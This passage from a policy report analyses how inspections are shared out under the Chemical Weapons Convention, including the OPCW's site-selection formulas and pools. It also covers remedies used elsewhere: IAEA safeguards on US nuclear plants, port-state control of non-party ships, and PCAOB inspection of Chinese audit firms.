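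Whether the United States had caught up depends on the measure. The prediction was roughly right for Schedule 2 plants, the subject of the original grievance. If the 18 first visits that the Commerce Department expected in 2000 took place, and most were to Schedule 2 plants, then with the nine visits in 2001 inspectors would have reached nearly all the American plants on that list. By then, a typical Schedule 2 plant in either Germany or the United States would have had one inspection.

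The limits on re-inspections helped bring this about. Inspectors made three return visits to Schedule 2 plants in 1999, three in 2000 and four in 2001. The early reporters had agreed to accept ten in 2000 alone, but they received that many over three years. If inspectors had used the reserved visits of 1999 and 2000 to return to European and Asian plants, many of those plants would have been on their second or third inspection before the first American one began, and the United States would have taken much longer to catch up.

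The evidence is thinner for the other kinds of plant. The United States was one of eight countries with ten or more inspectable Schedule 3 plants, but in 2001 it received no Schedule 3 inspections and only one inspection at an organic chemical plant. France, Germany, Italy and Japan had no Schedule 3 inspections that year either, so this was not special treatment. The United States hosted 35 industry inspections of all kinds between May 2000 and September 2002.

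A cash shortage also distorts the comparison for 2001. Some members had not paid their contributions, and the OPCW carried out only 75 of the 132 industry inspections in its budget. It made 70% of the planned Schedule 2 visits but only 29% of the planned Schedule 3 visits. So the gap narrowed partly because American plants received more inspections and partly because everyone else received fewer than planned. An Acronym Institute report on the members' 2001 conference describes the meeting as clearly dominated by the search for a budget.

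The United States had been slow to pay for inspections as well as to submit its declarations. According to Kelle, in May 2000 members still owed the OPCW 9.8 million guilders for inspections of their weapons sites, and the United States owed about three quarters of that. This debt probably does not explain the 2001 shortage, because by the end of 2000 members had paid 86% of everything the OPCW had billed them for these inspections.

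### A common rule for mixtures

Even with equal numbers of visits, inspection would have been uneven while American plants reported under a looser rule, which set an 80% limit for mixtures containing Schedule 3 chemicals.

The May 2000 conference decided that, from 1 January 2002, members had to declare mixtures containing more than 30% of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a chemical in part B of Schedule 2. Part B lists mainly ingredients for chemical weapons. The delegates could not agree on part A, which covers more toxic substances, and asked the organisation's scientific advisers to study it. Some members thought 30% was still too high, and others disliked the long wait before the rule applied.

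Kelle infers that members allowed more than 19 months so that the US government could correct its own law and accept the compromise. The United States had in effect set the date for everyone. The new limit was still a gain, because it applied to the same mixture in every country.

The decision still depended on changes to national rules. As late as July 2003, Congress had no bill before it to amend the American act, so the agreed date alone does not show that American practice had changed.

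### A trade ban that missed late members

The treaty did contain one strong economic penalty, which took effect at almost the same time as the American declaration. From 29 April 2000, the treaty's third anniversary, members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members, as the OPCW (2000) had reminded them in February.

The May conference decided that products with no more than 1% of a part A chemical or 10% of a part B chemical could still be traded freely, as could consumer goods packaged for retail sale or individual use.

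The OPCW's yearly reports suggest that members took the ban seriously. The reports for 1999, 2000 and 2001 list Schedule 2 exports to non-members of 3,030, 206 and 67 tonnes, and members said that all the shipments in the last two reports had left before the ban began. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, which remained legal, hardly changed, at 4,868, 5,557 and 4,536 tonnes, so the fall in Schedule 2 exports was not just a result of there being fewer non-members. However, most of the fall came before the ban. Exporters may have been winding down in advance, but a single chemical accounted for two thirds of the 3,030 tonnes, and the end of one or two contracts could have had the same effect.

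The ban may also have encouraged some governments to join. Thirteen countries became members in 2000, compared with seven in 1999 and four in 2001. Several of the thirteen, such as Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Colombia, may have had chemical trade to protect, but Kiribati and Eritrea presumably joined for other reasons.

The ban applied only to trade with countries outside the treaty, and the United States had been a member since the day the treaty took effect. An American company could have kept trading Schedule 2 chemicals with Germany even if its government had never declared any plants, while a company in a country that had not ratified lost that trade when the ban began. The ban therefore gave governments a reason to ratify the treaty but not to carry it out promptly.

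The drafters could have made trade depend on a complete declaration instead. That would have hit American exporters and their customers abroad. It would also have cut off the 34 members that had still declared nothing at the end of 1999, many of them poor countries with no chemical industry to report. Under the treaty, a member that falls two full years behind on its dues automatically loses its vote. Kelle reported that 23 members were in that position in May 2000. No similar penalty applied to late declarations.

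### What moved Washington

The dates are little evidence that holding inspections back sped up the American law. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, before the 1999 budget and its reserved visits existed. The conference adopted the compromise for 2000 on 2 July 1999, and the Commerce Department published its draft regulations 19 days later, too soon to have written them in response. The declaration arrived in spring 2000, no earlier than the American delegate had predicted.

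The limits also affected the wrong people. American companies lost nothing when inspectors stayed away from plants in Germany or Japan. The US government did lose something, because it wanted other countries' industries inspected, and its delegate's complaint shows that this mattered to American diplomats. But the law was held up in Congress and by a dispute between two departments, and fewer inspections abroad did not make work harder for the people responsible for the delay.

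The annual conference itself is a better candidate. Clinton signed the executive order that ended the departments' quarrel three days before the delegates met. A president would have had good reason to want his delegation to have something to show when it faced the European complaint. The only evidence for this is the timing, and the order might have come that summer anyway. If the pressure did work, it worked through embarrassment and sped up one of the four steps.

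The OPCW had much more success with the smaller countries, and by other means. At the end of 1999, 34 of its 128 members had sent no initial declaration. During 2000, 42 members sent one, and by the end of the year only five declarations were missing, all from countries that had joined in the previous six months. The OPCW mostly credits a special effort by its own staff, and Kelle agrees, adding that a few member governments helped. Most of these countries had little or nothing to declare, so what they needed was help with the forms.

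## 2000 to 2026: sharing out chemical inspections by formula

By the end of 2000 nearly every member had sent its declaration, so the OPCW no longer needed special rules, like those in that year's budget, for the inspections of countries that had not sent one. But it still had far more sites than inspections. Most of the sites are what the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are on none of its three schedules.

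At the end of 2024 the OPCW counted 4,441 such sites above the inspection threshold, in 80 countries. Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or 3%. At that rate a site receives a visit about once every 32 years, compared with once every five or six years for a Schedule 2 site. Because inspectors visit so few sites, the method of choosing them largely determines which countries host inspectors.

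### What the treaty fixes

Part IX of the Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the rules for these sites. A government must list any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. It must also list any site where a single plant made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that many chemical weapons contain. Sites listed only for the second reason are open to inspection once a plant makes more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical. An inspection lasts at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

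The Technical Secretariat must choose sites at random, with weights for "equitable geographical distribution of inspections" and for what it knows about each site and the work done there. The annex also allows for proposals from member states, and required the members to agree in the treaty's third year how these would count. They had still not agreed by 2011, so the OPCW has called each of its later methods interim. For Schedule 3 sites, however, the Executive Council adopted a selection method in December 1999, according to the OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology* (2013).

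The annex also caps the number of inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical sites combined. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the number of plant sites the country has declared in those two categories, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. The Federation of American Scientists copy of Part VIII, which covers Schedule 3 sites, contains the same limit.

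A country with 40 sites can receive at most five visits (three plus 5% of 40), or one for every eight sites. For a country with 400 sites the same sum gives 23, but the cap limits it to 20, or one for every 20 sites. The sum reaches the cap at 340 sites. A country with 1,000 sites still receives no more than 20 visits, or one for every 50 sites, so the largest industries get the lightest inspection per site whatever formula the OPCW uses. Schedule 2 visits do not count towards the cap, so the cap would have done little about the European complaint of 1999.

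### From equal countries to weighted sites

*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) describes how the OPCW chose inspection sites until 2007. The Secretariat first drew a country, with each equally likely, and then drew a site within that country.

This treats governments equally but sites very unequally. Suppose three countries have 4, 40 and 400 sites, and the inspectors can make nine visits a year. The table shows how many visits each country can expect and, in brackets, a given site's chance of a visit.

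| Sites in the country | Equal chance per country | 2007 formula | Strict proportion to sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 (75%) | 1.0 (26%) | 0.1 (2%) |
| 40 | 3.0 (7.5%) | 2.2 (5.5%) | 0.8 (2%) |
| 400 | 3.0 (0.75%) | 5.8 (1.4%) | 8.1 (2%) |

If every country has an equal chance of inspection, a site in the smallest country is 100 times as likely to receive inspectors as a site in the largest. Within two years, inspectors would be returning to the same four sites, while nearly all of the 400 had never had a visit.

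The 2007 method, which governed inspections from 2008, draws sites directly. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the arithmetic. Each country receives geographical points according to its number of sites, *n*:

points = 1 + ½√n

So a country with 4 sites gets 2 geographical points, one with 40 gets about 4.2 and one with 400 gets 11. Because of the square root, a country's share of visits grows with its industry, but more slowly. Each country also gets technical points from the same formula, with the sum of its sites' relevance scores in place of *n*. Its chance in each draw is the average of its share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points. Within the country, sites share the geographical half of that chance equally and the technical half in proportion to their relevance scores.

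The middle column of the table assumes that every site has a score of 1, which makes the two kinds of points equal. A site in the smallest country is then about 18 times as likely to be inspected as a site in the largest, down from 100 times.

India's record partly fits the change. A country with a large chemical industry should get more inspections when the draw stops treating all countries alike. A chart from the NACWC, India's national authority under the treaty, shows 3 industry inspections in 2005, 17 in 2008 and 27 in 2013, counting all types of site. But the total had already jumped to 12 in 2006, two years before the new method applied, so the method can't explain the whole increase.

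### How the OPCW scores a site

The relevance score estimates how easily a site could make something dangerous. The version introduced in 2011, known as A15, is

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Organic chemical plants on the site | The number of plants |
| M | Yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more |
| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
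| P | Whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if so; 1 if not |
| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since the visit, divided by 10; 1 if there was none in the past 10 years |

The exponent makes a site with four plants count as 8 rather than 4. Production matters most in the middle range, presumably because the largest plants tend to make one product and are hard to convert. The Secretariat based the values of G on what its inspectors had found on earlier visits. The groups rated 7 include medicines and pesticides.

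A site might have four plants, one of which makes a fluorine compound, and produce 5,000 tonnes a year in a product group rated 7. If it has never had an inspection, it scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. If inspectors had visited three years earlier, A would be 0.3 and the score would fall to about 353. A site with one plant that makes 20,000 tonnes of a product in the lowest group, with none of the three elements, scores 1.

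Everything in the formula except the inspection date comes from the declaration. Members wanted better targeting without supplying more information, so the Secretariat had to work with broad production ranges and product codes. A company that reported the wrong product group could cut its score to a seventh of what it should be, and nobody might notice until an inspector arrived.

### Pools A, B, C and D

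The members pressed for better targeting. At their 2008 review conference, they said it would be desirable to direct these inspections towards sites more relevant to the treaty's purpose. The Executive Council endorsed the idea in 2010 and then appointed two ambassadors to lead consultations. The resulting method, known at the OPCW as S/962 after its document number, has applied since January 2012.

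Each year the Secretariat sorts the sites in each country that have never been inspected into thirds by score. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D. The Director-General first sets aside a share of the year's inspections for pool D. Of the rest, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C, and sites are drawn within each pool using the 2007 formula.

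Gulay and Forman give a 2015 budget of 169 visits to organic chemical sites, including 34 return visits. The remaining 135 first visits work out at about 115 from pool A, 13 or 14 from pool B and 7 from pool C. If the three pools are about the same size, a site in pool A is roughly 17 times as likely to be inspected as a site in pool C. The OPCW kept the lower pools in the draw for deterrence, so that no operator of an unremarkable site could be sure of avoiding inspection.

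Sorting sites within each country was a diplomatic choice, because it let the Secretariat aim at more relevant sites while leaving each country's expected number of visits essentially unchanged. The drawback is that pool A contains some less relevant sites, since the top third in a country with only simple plants may score lower than the bottom third elsewhere. If a country has only one uninspected site, the rounding rules always place it in pool B, whatever its score.

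### Fewer countries with uninspected sites

In October 2011 the Executive Council also set a guideline for spreading inspections across countries. At least 50%, and if possible 60%, of the countries with inspectable sites of any type should receive an industry inspection each year, and no country should go much longer than eight years without one.

The OPCW only just met the lower figure in 2019, when inspectors visited 41 of the 79 countries, or 52%. They went to organic chemical sites in 37 countries, a number that had been falling since 2016. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) expressed concern about this.

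The likely cause was the priority given to sites that had never been inspected, because small countries ran out of such sites first. By 2019 three quarters of the countries had almost none left. Another 15 were expected to run out within a few years, which would leave only four or five countries with many. The largest of these had about 940 uninspected sites. The treaty allowed it at most 20 inspections a year, so inspectors would need at least 47 years to reach them all.

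In 2019, after some members complained about how often inspectors returned to certain sites, the OPCW changed the method. This raised the number of countries in the next year's plan to 46 and made quick return visits to the same site less likely. The Secretariat warned at the time that the wider spread would probably not last, and it didn't. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the plan for 2022 covered organic chemical sites in 41 countries. One more country was due only for other types of inspection, which brought the total to 42 of 79 countries, or 53%.

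Both of those later figures describe plans. The pandemic limited inspectors to 82 industry inspections of all types in 2020, so they could not have followed a plan with 169 visits to organic chemical sites alone. The 2022 figure is also generous, because the OPCW calculated it from a list of 162 sites to keep it comparable with the year before, although the 2022 budget covered only 110.

In 2025 inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). If 80 countries still had inspectable sites, as at the end of 2024, inspectors visited 49% of those countries, slightly below the Council's minimum. The number of visits had also not recovered from the pandemic and was still below the 241 made in every year from 2015 to 2019. The OPCW's members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW,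 2025). The 2027 budget was preliminary, however, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a new draft that the Council considered in October 2026. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that worsening security and rising travel costs might make even the 210 visits impossible.

### Why relevance barely affects the choice within a pool

The pools direct inspectors towards the sites that matter more. In the plan for 2022, sites with scores of 100 or more made up 22% of inspectable sites and received 40% of the visits. But in both 2020 and 2023 the OPCW found that, within a pool, a higher score had little effect on a site's chance of selection.

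In pool A in 2022, sites scoring 100 or more were only slightly overrepresented, at 37% of the pool and 42% of the sites the computer picked. Sites scoring under 10 were 14% of the pool and 25% of those picked, so the least relevant sites were picked more often than they would have been in a plain lottery. The 2023 review states in one passage that the method selects relatively more low-scoring sites and in another that it selects relatively fewer.

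The formula itself accounts for much of the result, because it gives geographical points to countries, and a small country has few sites to divide them among. Suppose pool A contained only two sites from a small country, each with a score of 5, and 200 sites from a large country, each with a score of 200. A site in the small country would be about eleven times as likely to be selected for inspection as a site in the large one, although its score is one fortieth as high.

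The treaty's cap has a similar effect. When the draw gives a country more visits than the cap allows, the Secretariat reassigns the excess to other countries in the order of the draw. In 2022 the correlation between a country's number of inspectable sites and the number the computer selected was 0.98, and it fell to 0.89 after the Secretariat applied the cap.

In 2020 the Secretariat wrote that the method only partly achieved its goals and recommended improving the calculation within the pools. In 2023 it reported the same weakness but concluded that the method achieved its goals. In 2024 members were still discussing how well the selection worked.

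### Spreading visits or aiming them

The case for aiming visits at risk rests on their purpose. Under the annex, they are meant in particular to check that a site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Most organic chemical sites would be poorly suited to making weapons. With 3% of sites inspected each year, visiting one that could hardly make such chemicals takes a visit away from one that could.

Those who prefer an even spread can point to the treaty's words about equitable distribution. They can also argue, with good reason, that the score measures what a site could do but not what its government intends. A government that planned to cheat, and knew that inspectors went only to high-scoring sites, would pick a low-scoring one. Every member also promised to open its industry to inspection, and if inspectors hardly ever visit some countries, the other members must rely on what those governments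 tell them.

Sites that make medicines, pesticides and fluorine compounds score highest, so strict targeting would concentrate inspections on the companies and countries that specialise in them. Their competitors elsewhere would receive fewer inspections. That is close to the grievance of 1999, except that this time the cause would be a formula that the members had accepted.

In practice, the OPCW has settled between the two positions. In the plan for 2022, Asian countries had 59% of the inspectable sites and 51% of the visits, while Eastern Europe and Latin America together had 9% of the sites and 16% of the visits. Chance also plays a large part in any one year, and countries with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive from two to nine visits.

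The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the Secretariat can choose the country and the site separately. It could keep each country's expected number of visits the same and give the scores more weight in choosing sites within the country. Low-scoring sites would receive fewer visits, which would weaken deterrence there, but reserving a small share of visits for them, like the share for pool C, could preserve some of it. People disagree about how much to reserve, depending on whether they expect a cheat to use the most suitable site or the least suspicious one.

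Governments with large chemical industries do not always want fewer inspections. The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urged a return to 241 inspections a year. The OPCW carried out that many each year from 2015 to 2019, and India hosted between 19 and 25 of them annually. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200, and India hosted 14. A return to 241 would therefore probably mean more inspections in India.

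### Sites that never enter the draw

The OPCW pointed out in 2011 that any selection method depends on correct and timely declarations. If a government reports late, its sites may be missing from the draw, or the Secretariat may have to score them on old information.

Short delays are common and do limited harm. In 2024, 26 of the 102 members that sent an annual declaration on past activities missed the end-of-March deadline. The Secretariat has usually selected sites for the following year's inspections in early November, so a government that is a few months late can still have its sites included. But a country without a reporting law can stay out of the selection for years. At the end of 2024, 29 of the 193 members had not reported any law to carry out the treaty, although many of them may have little industry to declare.

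In the example with nine visits, if the country with 400 sites has declared nothing, the formula divides all nine between the other two, giving them about 2.9 and 6.1. The treaty caps them at three and five, so at least one visit goes unused. The two early reporters would together receive up to eight visits, instead of the three or so they could have expected if everyone had declared. The cap limits their extra load, but no change to how the formula weights declared sites can send inspectors to a country that has declared none.

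Inspectors often find mistakes in the declarations they receive, but these checks don't correct the omission of sites that nobody has listed. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Three visits were to organic chemical sites that turned out not to be inspectable.

The OPCW can partly check trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals because the exporting and importing countries both report each large shipment. The two countries' figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in 2023. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical, but each one gives the Secretariat a reason to ask questions. No second party reports production at an organic chemical site, so if a government leaves the site off its list, the OPCW has no other figure to compare.

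## 1967 to 2022: remedies tried for nuclear plants, ships and auditors

Governments in other fields tried to deal directly with whoever was escaping inspection, rather than change how inspectors divided up their visits. The United States and Britain volunteered their civil nuclear plants for inspection. Ports inspect ships from countries that never joined the shipping treaties. The United States threatened to bar foreign companies from its stock markets unless inspectors could examine their auditors.

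### An offer to open American and British plants

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, deliberately makes inspection unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are checks, including inspections, that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards.

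Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany, objected to this during the 1967 negotiations because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while competitors in nuclear-armed countries faced neither risk. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a US State Department history with the text of the later agreement, negotiators could not find treaty wording to resolve the objection, and by late 1967 it was a serious obstacle to the treaty.

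On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would accept them too. The IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to a newspaper report of 4 December 1967, kept in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the American offer was voluntary and covered more than 80 reactors.

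The State Department's history calls the two offers instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries. A government is likely to judge its own offer favorably, but West Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the importance of the offers.

The IAEA then had to work out how to pay for the inspections. The United States and Britain had about as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear countries put together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants with advanced designs or those sensitive in international competition, with lighter checks elsewhere. Italy, Japan and West Germany, three of the countries worried about unequal treatment, supported this proposal.

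Australia's criterion suited the complaint because visits to an American plant that competed with a German or Japanese one would expose the American company to the same interruptions and risk to its secrets. The IAEA would learn very little about the spread of nuclear weapons from visiting an ordinary American power station, since the United States already had them.

The final agreement left the United States in control of which plants it offered. The government lists eligible plants, the IAEA chooses from the list, and the government can remove a plant that takes on work of direct national security significance. The IAEA must use the same procedures there as in similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons. It also has to take account of an American requirement not to discriminate between similar American companies, because inspecting only one fuel manufacturer would have made inspection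 uneven within the United States.

The IAEA dealt with this by rotating its inspections. Until 1988 it chose a different commercial fuel plant and two different power reactors to inspect about every two years. A protocol to the agreement also let it require other plants to report on their nuclear material without routinely inspecting them. By the end of 1984, every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors had come under the full agreement or the protocol.

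### Three hundred plants listed, about twenty inspected

The agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. The United States listed more than 200 eligible plants, and early in 1981 the IAEA chose three for inspection.

White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* counts 209 inspections at 14 American plants between 1981 and 1990, or about 21 a year. The plants were six nuclear power stations, six fuel plants, a storage site and a gas-centrifuge uranium enrichment plant. The enrichment plant was the kind of advanced site that Australia had in mind, and inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to its centrifuge halls. The Department of Energy cancelled the enrichment project in 1985.

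The purpose of the inspections changed in 1994. Since then, the IAEA has made more than 600 visits to five Department of Energy sites, mainly to check uranium and plutonium that the United States no longer needed for defence. The visits helped disarmament but did little for a Japanese fuel company competing with an American one.

By 2017 the list had grown to about 300 plants, and inspectors had visited about 20 of them since 1981. The share is lower among plants licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which include the commercial ones. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last updated in December 2020, reports that twelve of the more than 250 listed plants had been inspected since 1980, or fewer than one in twenty.

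The main reason was money, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). Soon after 1993 the IAEA calculated that safeguards on all civil nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American research centre, estimated that covering all nuclear material in those five countries plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 days of inspectors' time a year. The IAEA was using 8,200 at the time.

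For at least twelve years, until 2009, the IAEA added inspections in nuclear-weapon states only where it saw a specific benefit or a member state would pay. Some of these inspections resulted from commercial contracts. Russia supplied China with two enrichment plants and made safeguards at one of them a condition of the deal. Some contracts for reprocessing used fuel in France and Britain also require safeguards on the plutonium.

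The offers did not equalise inspection, but how much that matters depends on their purpose. When President Jimmy Carter recommended the agreement to the Senate, he said it showed that the United States believed safeguards put no one at a commercial disadvantage. Inspecting a few plants can demonstrate this if inspectors treat them the same way as plants abroad. If inspection had ruined a fuel manufacturer's business, American companies would have found out and complained to their own government.

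Some governments still wanted more than a demonstration. At an IAEA board meeting in June 2013, one member urged the nuclear-weapon states to open more of their plants, particularly those for enrichment and reprocessing. But countries like West Germany and Japan had more bargaining power in 1967, when they could still refuse to sign the treaty, than they did after joining it.

### The Additional Protocol: signed in 1998, in force in 2009

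In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It allows visits at short notice and environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. The United States signed its own version a year later, again with an exclusion for national security, and then took more than ten years to bring it into force.

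| Step | Date | Time since the line above |
|---|---|---|
| United States signs | 12 June 1998 | |
| President sends the protocol to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 47 months |
| Senate consents | March 2004 | 23 months |
| President signs the implementing law | December 2006 | 33 months |
| Protocol enters into force | 6 January 2009 | 25 months |

Senator Richard Lugar (2004), who introduced the implementing bill, told the Senate that the administration had not sent Congress a text for it until November 2003, more than five years after signing the Additional Protocol. When the law passed, officials thought the protocol could be in force within six months (World Nuclear News, *USA to implement Additional Protocol*), but it took two more years.

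The Senate had made its consent conditional on procedures to protect secrets during inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* explains that five departments and the NRC had to write rules and procedures to meet this condition. Commerce and State, whose dispute had delayed the chemical declaration, were among them. The nuclear protocol took longer than the chemical treaty, which had taken a little over seven years from U.S. signature to declaration.

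The consequences were much smaller, though. The United States had missed no treaty deadline, because it was not obliged to have a protocol. The IAEA inspected few American plants anyway, so the delay is unlikely to have sent many extra inspectors to other countries. World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* called the American protocol "largely symbolic", but the United States was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force.

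### Inspecting ships whose governments never joined

A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, has the main duty to make it follow international rules. Owners can often choose where to register, so if a shipping treaty bound only its members' ships, an owner could avoid it by re-registering in a non-member country. This problem is potentially worse for ships than for chemical factories, which can't be moved to another country through paperwork alone.

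The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, deals with ships from countries that haven't joined a convention through a "no more favourable treatment" clause. A country that joins a convention with this clause must not treat ships from non-members better than ships from members. RISK4SEA's *1.5 Ships of Non-Parties*, which reproduces part of the IMO's inspection procedures, lists six conventions and protocols with the clause. They cover safety at sea, how heavily a ship may be loaded, pollution, crew training, harmful hull paints and ballast water.

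Port inspectors apply the clause. The IMO's *Port State Control* describes port inspections as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. An inspector normally starts with the ship's certificates and general condition, and looks further if something seems wrong.

A ship from a non-member has no certificate under the convention, so the inspector has to judge the ship and crew more directly. The procedures call for inspections and a level of safety and environmental protection equivalent to those for members' ships. If the ship falls short, the port can restrict or hold it until the owner fixes the problem. The IMO still revises these procedures, and The Manila Times' *IMO activates new port inspection protocols* (2026) reports that the latest version took effect on 1 January 2026.

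Ship Inspection's *What is the "no more favourable treatment" rule?* gives the example of Annex VI to the pollution convention, which limits air pollution from ships. Many countries have not joined it, but a ship under one of their flags must still meet its requirements to pass inspection in a member's port. The owner must therefore pay for much the same equipment as a competitor from a member country. The inspection may also take longer, because the ship lacks a certificate showing some of what the inspector needs to know.

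The clause protects countries that join early. Lo Piccolo, in *What is the "no more favourable treatment" clause*, guidance from the Bahamas' shipping registry, writes that it is meant to keep those countries' ships from being at a competitive disadvantage. The Bahamas registers ships for owners from many countries, so it has good reason to care whether joining a treaty leads those owners to register their ships elsewhere.

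The rule can have an effect without every port taking part. If a quarter of the ports a ship might use belong to members, and it chooses ports at random, the chance of making ten calls without entering a member's port is 0.75^10, or about 6%. Real ships follow trade routes, so the chance could be much higher or lower, but an owner who wants to be free to accept cargo for any large port has to keep the ship up to standard. Governments have also formed nine regional agreements to coordinate their inspections, which makes it harder to avoid a strict port by using its neighbour.

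The rule also covers ships from late members, because ports inspect ships whether or not their flag states have finished their own legislation. The chemical treaty's trade ban, by contrast, applied only to non-members, so it did not affect the United States.

Port control doesn't cover ships that trade only between non-members' ports or stay in their own country's waters. An inspector also sees only the ship's condition that day. Ports need trained inspectors, and ships lose time in harbour. A country that admits foreign ships can set conditions for entry, and no owner has to send a ship to a foreign port. That is a reply to governments outside a convention, which could object that their ships have to follow rules those governments never accepted. The IMO says the inspections can be "extremely effective", which is plausible, though the IMO promotes them.

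### A threat to delist companies with uninspected auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever the firms are based. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the work papers in which the auditors recorded their checks, and interview the staff. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

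By 2022 the PCAOB was working in more than 50 jurisdictions, but it still lacked full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese law requires companies to keep records of their business in China inside the country, and secrecy laws limit what foreigners may see (The Accountant). Chinese authorities said that access was possible under a cooperation agreement, but in December the board complained that the authorities' positions had persistently prevented the two sides from concluding such agreements or carrying them out fully (PCAOB, 2021).

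A Chinese company could therefore raise money in New York with an auditor that the board could not inspect, while its British or Japanese competitors used auditors that the board could inspect. The Chinese government blocked inspections of Chinese auditors even though they had registered with the board and American law already covered them, so the cause was not a missing reporting law.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Each year the board would decide whether a foreign government's position prevented it from fully inspecting that country's audit firms. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would identify the companies that used those firms. If a company was identified three years in a row, the SEC would ban trading in its shares.

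The board made its first finding on 16 December 2021, against both mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 audit firms there had signed reports for 191 public companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. Because 2021 counted as the first year, a third finding at the end of 2023 could have led to a ban.

China began cooperating before it signed a formal agreement. In March 2022 the board opened investigations of two mainland firms and one in Hong Kong, and by April the China Securities Regulatory Commission was helping with the board's requests for documents. On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with the commission and China's finance ministry.

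According to a PCAOB fact sheet (2022), access had to meet three conditions. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its inspectors would see complete work papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview or take testimony from anyone involved in the audits. Each condition blocked a way of giving access in name only, such as offering a few harmless audits or blacking out important pages.

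### The first inspections

More than 30 of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined four audits at each. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously not let the board inspect, including those of large state-owned companies. They added one audit after a firm gave them new information on the first day.

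The board reported that it had received everything it asked for, and on 15 December 2022 it withdrew its finding against China, which reset the count towards a trading ban. CCH's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022), issued the same day, was more critical because it had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress to secure compliance with a basic rule.

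Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two later that month. The agreement and the first inspections came before the change, so the amended law did not produce them, although the prospect of it may have helped. The change mattered more for keeping access open, because if China blocks inspections again, companies will have a year less before they face a ban.

In May 2023, the board reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each of these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. Investors therefore had less assurance than the audit reports implied, though the accounts were not necessarily false.

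Seven out of eight is well above the 46% rate across all the firms that the board inspected in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). But eight audits are a small sample, and the inspectors had looked for risky audits and ones previously closed to them. Erica Williams, who chaired the board, also said that first inspections in other countries had found similar problems. That supports inspecting every firm, since firms seem to arrive at their first inspection with faults that nobody has yet made them correct.

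The board says it gained access because of the threat of delisting. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. More than a decade of talks had failed, and the agreement came 20 months after the act and eight months after the first finding. According to Rappler (2023), the access spared about 200 China-based companies possible removal from American exchanges.

The United States never had to carry out the threat, which limited the harm. A ban would have hurt companies that could not change Chinese secrecy law, and their investors. The Europeans who limited chemical inspections in 1999 also put pressure on people who had not caused the delay. The American threat differed because the Chinese government could remove the obstacle and had reason to care about the companies a ban would hurt.

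### Has access lasted?

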